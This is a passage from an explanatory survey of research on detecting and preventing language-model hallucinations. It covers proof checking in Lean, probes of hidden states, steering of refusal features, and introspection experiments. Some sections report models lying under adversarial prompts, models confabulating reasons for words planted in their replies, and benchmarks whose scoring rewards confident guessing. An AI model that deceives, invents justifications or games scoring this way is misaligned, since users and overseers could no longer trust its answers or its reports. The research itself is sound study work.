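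These error rates are probably higher than a document check would have on ordinary claims. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and counted any answer that differed from the majority of 100 human annotators as an error. But correlated errors are a problem for document checks too. A second model given the same passage has no new evidence, and may misread the passage in the same way as the first.

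A proof checker avoids the problem of interpretation for mathematical statements. In the programming language Lean, a proof is a piece of code, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. Lean can't check facts such as a person's birthday, because they don't follow from the axioms of mathematics. A sound checker has a false acceptance rate of zero, so the rate of false answers, *gm*, is also zero, however bad the generator is. If 99% of the generator's proofs are wrong, it needs about a hundred attempts on average to find a valid one, which takes more time and computing.

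The history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how a separate reviewer can catch an error that the author missed. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In the first year after a large prize was announced in 1908, people produced 621 incorrect proofs. In 1993, Andrew Wiles presented a proof he believed was correct. Two months into an intensive review, a mathematician's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair.

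In August 2026, dozens of agents running on an Anthropic model wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes several early attempts that failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped coordinating effectively. Work from these attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate code. Once the proof checker Lean has accepted a result, it remains valid even if the larger attempt fails. The finished proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, too much for a person to check line by line, but Lean checked those lines, so nobody has to trust the agents' judgement of them.

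Lean is itself software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made a tiny bogus proof of the same theorem appear valid. When asked for a slice of text at an enormous position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled code gave the whole text. That contradiction made it possible to "prove" anything. The bug was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The bogus proof could also be spotted from a list of its assumptions, which included an extra one, trust in the compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't rely on that assumption.

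More fundamentally, Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally requires *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number meets that condition, so Lean will accept a trivial proof. The proof is valid, but anyone who takes it as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is mistaken.

Anthropic guarded against this with a program that compared the final statement with the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. The statement takes only a few lines, so a mathematician can also check it by reading it. The thousands of intermediate results are harder to inspect. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares some of them with the corresponding published papers. Some covered only the special curves that the proof needed, and others used different definitions.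 None of the differences was a mathematical error, and the final theorem doesn't depend on whether its intermediate steps match the papers. The differences would matter to someone who mistook an intermediate result for the published theorem and tried to use it elsewhere. Asher had one AI agent report the differences and a second challenge the report, so judging what the formal statements meant again depended on the opinions of models.

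## Do a model's internal states show that an answer is false?

A verifier judges the text of an answer, but the hidden states the model computed while writing it might contain signs of error that the text doesn't show. For example, a model's hidden states could differ between an answer about a person who wasn't in its training data and an answer about a celebrity, even if both answers are worded with equal confidence.

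Researchers look for signs of false answers in a model's hidden states by training small classifiers, called probes, on those states. If a probe can pick out the model's false answers, the model may have had the information it needed to reject them. But a probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with truth, so the result depends on how researchers train and test it.

### Training a probe on true and false sentences

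Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that a model needs some notion of truth to predict text well. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that people used to believe this, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" may go on to the other planets. A model that predicts both continuations well should have different hidden states after the two sentences.

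To test this, they needed sentences labeled as true or false. They took tables of facts about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies, and wrote true sentences such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". They made false sentences by using a value from another row, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT generated the sentences for a sixth topic, general science, and two people checked them. The full set had 6,084 sentences.

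They ran each sentence through a model and recorded the last token's hidden state at one layer, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict "true" or "false" from those numbers alone. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning what true sentences about one topic, such as cities, have in common.

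With Meta's OPT-6.7B, the probe did best at layer 20 of 32, where it labelled 71% of the sentences correctly. Its accuracy ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities and companies, compared with about 50% for guessing. With Llama 2 7B, it averaged 83%. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% with representations from BERT, an older language model. OPT did no better when the researchers showed it a few labelled sentences and asked it to judge the next one.

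An internal sign that an answer is false may come too late to prevent the error. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model writes one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. After "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest.

### Reading the model's own answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, moved from prepared sentences to answers that models had written. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions from ten datasets. The researchers marked each answer right or wrong and trained a simpler probe to predict the mark. A probe of this kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

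score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *h*s are the numbers in the hidden state. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that wrong answers score differently from right ones.

The AUROC depended heavily on the choice of token. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. For Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.71 at the last token of the whole reply and 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer. It was already 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Orgad and colleagues think this early signal reflects how able the model is to answer the question.

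The probe did better than the model's token probabilities (0.75 at best) and better than asking the model whether its answer was true (0.74 at best). But a probe trained on one dataset worked on another only if both required similar skills, such as recalling facts. Otherwise it was no better than the token probabilities. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth. Each probe may instead have detected something other than truth that correlated with correct answers in its own dataset.

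### What else a probe can pick up

If the model finds every false sentence in a probe's training set unlikely, a probe that responds only to unlikelihood would get a perfect score on that set but fail on a popular myth. Researchers can detect this problem by testing the probe on cases where the likely answer is false.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did so with eight published probes, using models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt contained a scoring rule that rewarded false answers and several examples of it, which made the next false answer more likely than the true one. Another told the model to answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 then appeared as "(13)" and a false one as "[11]", so only the false answer followed the instruction. In the remaining test, the model played a character who privately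 believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.

Every older probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on simple facts that included answers in conflict with instructions, passed all three, so the older probes' training data probably explains much of their failure. But the researchers designed the new probe with these weaknesses in mind, and it may have others. The tests also concern lies, and a model that hallucinates may not have the right answer at all, which leaves even less for a probe to detect.

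*Grounding Probes* (2026) detects hallucinations from the hidden states of a separate "observer" model that processes the finished text. Some of the evidence must therefore be available to a model that did not write the answer, so a successful probe does not prove that the writer's own hidden states signaled the error. The study did not measure how much better the writer's hidden states would do.

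### Obama and Chicago

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the hidden states read by probes mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject. Recall usually produces a true answer, but it can also produce a false one.

In the paper's example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", and a model could use that link to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". This would be an associated hallucination, meaning an error driven by a strong learned link with the subject. (The paper's example of a true answer from the same link, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also wrong, since he taught there but did not study there.) A model that has learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston might guess that she was born in Portland, which would be an unassociated hallucination.

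To sort real errors this way, they relied on earlier findings about how models recall facts. Early layers build up information about a person at the tokens of the person's name. In the middle layers, attention, which lets one token's hidden state draw on those of earlier tokens, carries that information to the last token of the prompt. The upper layers then extract the answer.

The researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences, each asking for someone's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, blocked attention from the name, and recorded the probabilities again. They measured the change by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. A large change meant the model had been relying on the name. They counted a wrong answer as associated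 if its change was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

By this test, 16% of Llama's errors were associated. The cut-off is strict, since some correct answers also fall below their own average, so the unassociated group probably includes errors in which the model drew on the name to some extent.

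Associated errors were more common for famous people. The researchers divided the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. In the most popular group, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated hallucinations and 14% were associated, so associated errors made up nearly 30% of the mistakes. If people mostly ask chatbots about well-known subjects, the overall count understates how often they will see these errors.

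The blocking test defines the two groups, so it can't also be evidence that associated errors resemble correct answers. Cheang and colleagues therefore corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token of the prompt. This changed Llama's output about as much for associated errors as for correct answers, and less for unassociated errors. In the upper layers, the last-token hidden states for unassociated errors also formed a separate cluster, while those for associated errors overlapped with those for correct answers. The cluster probably forms because little information about an unknown person reaches the last token, so its hidden state mostly reflects the wording that all the prompts share.

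### How well the detectors work

For each kind of error, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors and tested them on 200 more of each. They also tried two signals that need no access to hidden states. The AUROCs for Llama were:

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the name's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe of attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
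| Probe of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the name | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The answer's probability and the name's popularity were no better than guessing at detecting associated errors. The probes did a little better, so the hidden states contain some information about these errors, but not enough to be useful. At a cut-off of 0.5, the last-token probe caught 60% of associated errors but also flagged 32% of correct answers. At the same cut-off, the probe for unassociated errors caught 87% and flagged 7.5% of correct answers.

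If those rates held for all of Llama's answers, a check for unassociated errors would block about 6,400 of those errors and about 260 correct answers. A check for associated errors would block about 850 of those errors and about 1,100 correct answers.

Checking whether five sampled answers agreed had the same weakness, with an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. Llama tends to repeat an associated error, much as it repeats a correct answer.

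The researchers then tried to train Llama itself to abstain. They gave it 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, with refusals as the target answers, and 1,000 that it had answered correctly, with the answers unchanged. On new questions, Llama declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It declined only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about as often as it declined questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

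Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Their evidence supports this for short facts about people, but leaves open that hidden states also reflect truth to some extent. Much of their analysis concerns the last token of the prompt, before the model has written an answer, and Orgad's team had found a stronger signal in the answer itself. Gekhman's probe, which ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", also suggests that hidden states can help identify a tempting error when the right answer is available for comparison.

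### A signal in the answer itself

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, looked for the source of the signal in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect wrong answers, then blocked attention from the key words of each question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?" They called the signal question-anchored if the probe's prediction changed and answer-anchored if it stayed the same.

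The answers fell into two distinct groups. Blocking the key words changed the probe's output a lot for some answers, but had almost no effect at any layer for the others, the answer-anchored cases. Blocking randomly chosen words from the question did little in either group. The researchers also removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's output hardly changed for the answer-anchored cases, so the probe was using evidence from the answer in those cases.

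Luo and colleagues found the answer-anchored signal mostly with obscure subjects, where the models were less accurate. The question-anchored signal was more common for well-known subjects, where associated hallucinations are also most common. This may limit how well the answer-anchored signal can catch associated hallucinations, even though it doesn't depend on recall about the subject.

The question-anchored signal may be a sign of recall. If a probe uses signs of recall to classify answers as true, blocking the subject's name removes those signs and should change the classification. This would explain why answers with this signal were more often correct and concerned more popular subjects. If so, the two studies' findings are largely consistent, and the newer study adds a separate signal for cases where recall is weak.

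Combining the signals did improve detection. One method increases the answer's attention to the question when a case looks question-anchored and reduces it when the case looks answer-anchored. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Those scores pool all errors, so the gain could come mostly from unassociated errors.

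*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also pools different kinds of error, training a single detector on Gemma 2 9B to cover everything from wrong numbers to wrong names. Cheang's team recommends separate scores for associated and unassociated errors, because a high average can hide the fact that a detector nearly fails on the associated ones.

### True, false or neither

Most probes have only two labels, which is awkward when a model has learned nothing about the subject. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third. With *K* for what the model learned in training, they define a statement's status for the model as follows:

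- true, if P(statement | *K*) ≥ *ζ*
- false, if P(opposite of the statement | *K*) ≥ *ξ*
- neither, if both probabilities fall short

The thresholds *ζ* and *ξ* set how much probability the model must give a statement or its negation for the statement to count as true or false for that model. Suppose both are 0.8, and the model gives "Bissau is in Congo" a probability of 0.4 and its negation 0.6. An atlas shows that the statement is false, but for this model it is neither true nor false. A probe trained on the atlas's labels may learn a distinction that the model doesn't make.

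Researchers tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements used invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", to stand for things a model can't have learned. Three common probes, adapted so that they could return no verdict, still often labelled these statements true or false with confidence. The probes did moderately well on the topic they were trained on and worse on the others. In some settings, asking the model directly was more accurate than using the probes.

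Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" and combined their scores. Their method also searches the whole sentence for informative tokens, instead of looking only at the end. It transferred better to new topics. The pattern for "false" wasn't simply the reverse of the pattern for "true", and "neither" had a pattern of its own.

To avoid unassociated hallucinations, a model would need a "neither" signal, so that it could abstain whenever the signal appeared. The study is less encouraging about associated hallucinations. One of its false statements places the Nepalese city of Dharān in Ecuador, which is not a likely mistake. The models also processed sentences that someone else had written, so the results don't show how well the method would catch a model's own errors.

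### Famous athletes and invented ones

Another drawback of invented names is that their spelling alone may be unusual to a model. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, controlled for this by including real but obscure names. The study asked four Polish models called Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, about athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The prompt for people was, in Polish, "Who is [name]? Answer in one sentence."

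At the end of the question, before any answer, a probe separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. A cruder method, which needs no labelled examples, did nearly as well. It takes the numbers that a layer computes at that point, squares each one and divides by the total, which gives shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on that add up to 1. Then

concentration = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …

If one of four numbers makes up the whole total, the concentration is 1, and if all four are equal, it is 0.25. Unfamiliar names produced more spread-out activity. The better of this measure and a similar one scored between 0.95 and 1.00 in every model and category. It scored 0.97 to 1.00 on famous versus obscure real athletes, so odd spelling can't be the main explanation.

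The models' answers about famous athletes were often unreliable. The smallest model got all five answers right for none of the 42 athletes, and the three larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19. Under a more lenient judge, which ignored harmless omissions and cut-off sentences, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Small models often identified the athlete correctly but then invented an achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

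Hidden states were a poor guide to which answers about the famous athletes were wrong. In the comparisons with enough data, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 with no clear pattern. The highest figure came from the largest model, which made errors about only nine athletes, and Brzezinka treats it as suggestive. Many of the errors about famous athletes may be associated hallucinations, but the study didn't test this by blocking attention to the names.

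For unfamiliar names, the signal was present, but the Bielik models declined to answer in only 2 of 2,520 responses about athletes, two-thirds of which concerned obscure or invented ones. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged abstention, but Google's Gemma 4 12B had the same prompt and declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes. The Bielik models' hallucinations about unfamiliar names therefore look like evaluation failures in which a signal existed but had no effect.

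A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), covered 12 models and 1,200 real Polish names with different amounts of Wikipedia traffic. In models trained heavily on Polish, the familiarity score rose with a name's popularity (average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57). In Gemma 4 and Qwen3 it barely rose (0.11 at most), though it still separated real names from invented ones. The signal's strength may therefore depend on how much a model has learned about the region. Brzezinka also found that detectors that examined the finished answer predicted errors better on average than those that used only the question.

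### What larger models might change

In the models tested so far, internal states usually give a usable warning of a false answer when the question is about a name that was rare in the training data. This warning often appears before the model starts to answer. When the model attaches a wrong fact to a well-known name, the warning is weak or absent. Most of these models are small by current standards, because outside researchers can read internal states only in publicly released models, and large ones are expensive to run.

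Increasing a model's size alone may not make its errors easier to detect. In the Two Pathways experiments, a standard probe had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.89 on four datasets with Llama 3 8B, and between 0.74 and 0.87 with Llama 3 70B.

The mix of errors could change more. A larger model has learned something about more people, so a smaller share of its errors should be unassociated. In Cheang's data, associated errors made up a far larger share of the mistakes for famous people than for obscure ones. If a very large model has learned as much about most people as Llama 3 8B has about celebrities, a bigger share of its errors would come without a clear warning. The comparison of Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters fits this, since the larger model made far fewer errors but almost as many high-confidence ones.

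However, a larger model is more likely to have stored the true fact as well, and a probe might be able to detect the conflict between the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often chose the wrong scientist even though it could answer separate questions about both candidates correctly. Those errors would be a good test of this, but only Anthropic has access to that model's hidden states.

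## Does a model act on its own signs of ignorance?

The hidden states of the Polish Bielik models separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but the models almost never declined to answer a question about an athlete. A probe can show that a warning signal exists, but to find out whether a model uses it, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes.

One way to test whether a model acts on its own signs of ignorance is steering, which means adding numbers to the model's hidden states while it runs. If steering makes a famous name look unfamiliar to the model, and the model then declines a question it would normally answer, the sign of unfamiliarity helps determine whether it answers.

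### Making a famous name look unfamiliar

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tried this on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. To find a signal to change, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of fixed patterns, called features:

hidden state ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is the pattern for one feature, each *a* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. The autoencoder has thousands of features, but most are inactive for any given token, so researchers can often work out what a feature responds to. To steer with a feature, they add a multiple of its pattern to the hidden state.

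The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they searched for features that were active for one group and not the other across all four kinds of name. One feature responded to unknown names such as Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, and to slightly altered versions of real names, such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

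Adding this feature made the chat version of the smaller model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, many of which it would otherwise have answered. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding a feature for known names had a weaker, opposite effect. The model normally declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, but it invented facts about him when the known-name feature was added.

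These additions were about twice the size of the hidden state, and a change that large could disrupt a model in many ways. Removing the unknown-name pattern provides better evidence. When the researchers altered the model's parameters so that no part of it could produce the pattern, the model declined to answer far fewer questions. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

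The autoencoder was trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions, yet its features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal that the base model already had.

The same signal also affects recall. Facts about a person reach the end of the prompt through later layers' attention to the person's name, and adding the unknown-name feature reduced that attention. One signal can therefore influence both what the model generates as a possible answer and whether it answers.

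Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature whose activation just before an answer predicted whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature responded to passages about things nobody knows yet, such as the cause of a fire. They had excluded every question the model declined to answer, so wherever the feature correctly signalled an error, the model had answered anyway.

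### A familiar name switches off the refusal

In 2025, researchers traced how such features influence one another in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude responded that it couldn't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this response. Features that are active whenever a user talks to the assistant switch this group on, so declining appears to be Claude's default. Features for unfamiliar names make the group more active.

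When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude replied "Basketball". Strengthening those features on the question about Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

This explains one of Claude's natural hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. The features for known names were active, though less so than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers weakened them enough, Claude declined to answer. Without any steering, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

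Claude had a check here that affected its answer, but the check responded to whether the name was familiar when it should have responded to whether Claude could recall a paper. This is a different problem from a warning signal that has no effect. People can make a similar mistake. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites research suggesting that people judge whether they have memorised something partly by how familiar it seems.

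A familiarity check would also explain why training Llama 3 8B to decline questions about obscure people hardly affected its associated hallucinations, which are more common for famous people.

The circuit is only part of the explanation. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question, and the other interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

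### Models that answer by default

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found the reverse in Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei asked the model 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some were well known, some were obscure, and 488 were about events after the model's training data ended. Qwen answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and declined 147.

All 147 refusals were for questions about the recent events, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. Qwen declined none of the obscure older questions and got about two-thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the best actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony. Its refusals seem to depend more on a recent date in the question than on any sign that it lacks the answer.

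A probe could still predict, before Qwen produced its first word, whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only information about the question, so it was detecting more than the date. For Gemma 2 2B, the advantage was 16.3 points.

Kazei then pushed Qwen's hidden state along the probe's direction once, just before it started to reply. The table shows what happened to 30 questions of each kind:

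| Original reply | Pushed towards declining | Pushed towards answering |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 97% opened like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one | 10% became refusals |
| Refusal | All stayed refusals | 77% became wrong answers |
| Right answer | 57% stayed right | 93% stayed right |

Qwen's refusals usually open with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Pushing its hidden state made it write "As", but it often continued with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing that first word without changing the hidden state produced about the same share of refusals. The push therefore controlled how the reply began, but only partly controlled whether Qwen answered.

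Kazei also searched 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder. Several were linked to refusals, including one that produces the opening "As", but none marked wrong answers in general. The features most active before wrong answers reflected the topic or phrasing of the question. The autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states, so another autoencoder might find a general feature for wrong answers. Still, the result suggests that Qwen hallucinates by using its usual process for answering even when it lacks the relevant fact.

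If so, a model's default strongly affects what it does when it lacks information. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, and it abstains when recognition is missing because nothing suppresses the refusal. Qwen answers by default, so it hallucinates when a fact is missing unless something triggers a refusal.

Post-training probably determines whether a model declines or guesses by default when it doesn't know the answer. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen answered about the same number of Kazei's questions correctly, but Llama declined 97.5% of the recent questions it didn't get right, compared with 37% for Qwen. Meta's post-training for Llama 3 included teaching it to decline questions that it had confidently answered wrongly.

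That training may also have strengthened the signal itself. On the PopQA questions, a probe of Llama's hidden states predicted whether its answers were correct 24.9 points better than the question alone did. The advantage was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei found nothing like Meta's method in the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma. However, Ferrando and colleagues quote Gemma 2's developers as saying they included examples that encourage refusals. The details of such training may therefore matter more than whether a developer does any.

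### Knowing that a question has no answer

In another experiment, a strong internal signal that a question was unanswerable seems to have had no effect on whether the model answered. Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B about 2,300 answerable questions from existing collections and 1,000 unanswerable ones, which were subjective, hypothetical, contradictory or about the future. A probe of the hidden states at the end of the question distinguished the two kinds with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over both kinds. But Llama declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

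It also declined 27% of the answerable questions, so its refusals were no better than random at picking out the questions it should have declined. On average, its hidden states marked unanswerable questions more clearly as unanswerable when it answered them than when it declined them.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The answerable questions came from trivia collections, so the probe may have detected a difference in style. A classifier given only the question's text, like the one Kazei used, would have tested this. The researchers also counted any answer to an unanswerable question as a hallucination, although someone who asks a hypothetical question may want a discussion, and a sensible discussion can avoid false claims. They didn't steer the model, so they couldn't show what effect a stronger signal would have.

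### A word put in Claude's mouth

In prefilling, software writes part of a model's reply, and the model continues as if it had produced those words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used prefilling to test whether models from Anthropic, Lindsey's employer, can distinguish a planted word from their own.

The prompt gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind. The software then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply. When the user asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually said the word was an accident.

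Lindsey then repeated the conversation with one change. While Claude processed the sentence, before the planted reply, Lindsey added a pattern representing "bread" to its hidden states. This time Claude said that it had meant the word, and made up a reason why the sentence had brought it to mind. Claude then backed away from its rather strange explanation in the "bread" example, but not from a more plausible explanation in another example.

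Lindsey tested 50 sentence-word pairs. Claude called the planted word an accident less often when the added pattern matched that word than when it represented some other word. Adding the matching pattern after the planted reply had no similar effect. Claude's verdict therefore depended partly on what its hidden states contained before the reply, and not just on whether "bread" suited the sentence. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, but many other Claude models showed some.

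A model that invents a reason for a false signal is like a Capgras patient explaining why his wife feels like a stranger. But Lindsey changed the evidence and not the model's check on it, so the experiment is closer to Maher's one-factor theory than to the two-factor account.

This check also tests whether words were planted, not whether they are true. It should therefore accept a dissertation title that the model invented, because the model produced the title itself.

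Singh and colleagues doubt that experiments of this kind show models inspecting their own hidden states. They examined a related test, in which a model has to report whether someone has added a concept to its hidden states. When they steered four open models towards a concept with the prompt alone, the models often reported tampering. The reports may therefore reflect a general signal that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues didn't repeat the planted-word test, where the comparison with other words makes that explanation less likely. A general signal of this kind could still be enough to prevent hallucinations if it arose when an answer was false and the model acted on it.

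Models also react to text they didn't write, even when nobody asks them about it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how widely open models spread their probabilities over the next token. Larger models were more certain when continuing their own text than when continuing a similar reply from another model. When asked, they could also report planted text, but through a different mechanism that started only just before they had to give a verdict. Asking a model whether something is wrong may therefore reveal little about how it reacts when nobody asks.

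### Why guessing pays

If post-training sets the default, developers could train models to abstain more. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use give them a reason not to. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore gets the highest expected score by always answering, even when it is guessing a stranger's birthday and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

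"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, but a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

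*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise.

For example, the penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At a threshold of 0.5, the model that is 60% sure should answer too.

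Some human exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the instructions, because a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it hasn't been given. They also want the threshold added to well-known benchmarks. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little influence while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

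The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that benchmarks keep hallucinations going depends on an assumption about how developers respond to benchmarks, which the paper argues for but doesn't test. The scheme also works only if a model's confidence is informative. When asked who makes the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B gave the wrong answer "BMW" a probability of 76%. If it relied on that number, it would answer even with a threshold of 75%.

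### Similar accuracy, a third of the errors

OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last two rows of this table add the penalties, with each model's score given per hundred questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

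The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers. Subtracting one point for each false answer reverses the order. But it also puts GPT-5-thinking-mini below zero, so that model would have scored better by declining every question.

We can estimate how good GPT-5-thinking-mini's check was by assuming that it would also have got 24% right if it had answered everything. For every 100 questions, it then withheld 50 of its 76 false candidates and 2 of its 24 true ones. That is a false acceptance rate of 34% and a false rejection rate of 8%, so its abstentions were far from random.

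Reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to make a model abstain. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and suggested that they might use their reasoning to recognise when they didn't know the answer. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, hardly ever declined.

The GPT-5-thinking-mini figures date from August 2025, and newer models answer many more questions correctly. They still differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right, while two versions of Gemini 4 rarely gave wrong answers to theirs. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so newer models aren't always more cautious.

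AA-Omniscience's main score already uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 would raise the penalty to 9, and Fable 5.2's answers (79% right and about 12% wrong) would score about −29 instead of 67. A model that abstained on every question would score 0. Fable might abstain more if the question stated the threshold, and testing it that way would show whether it can.

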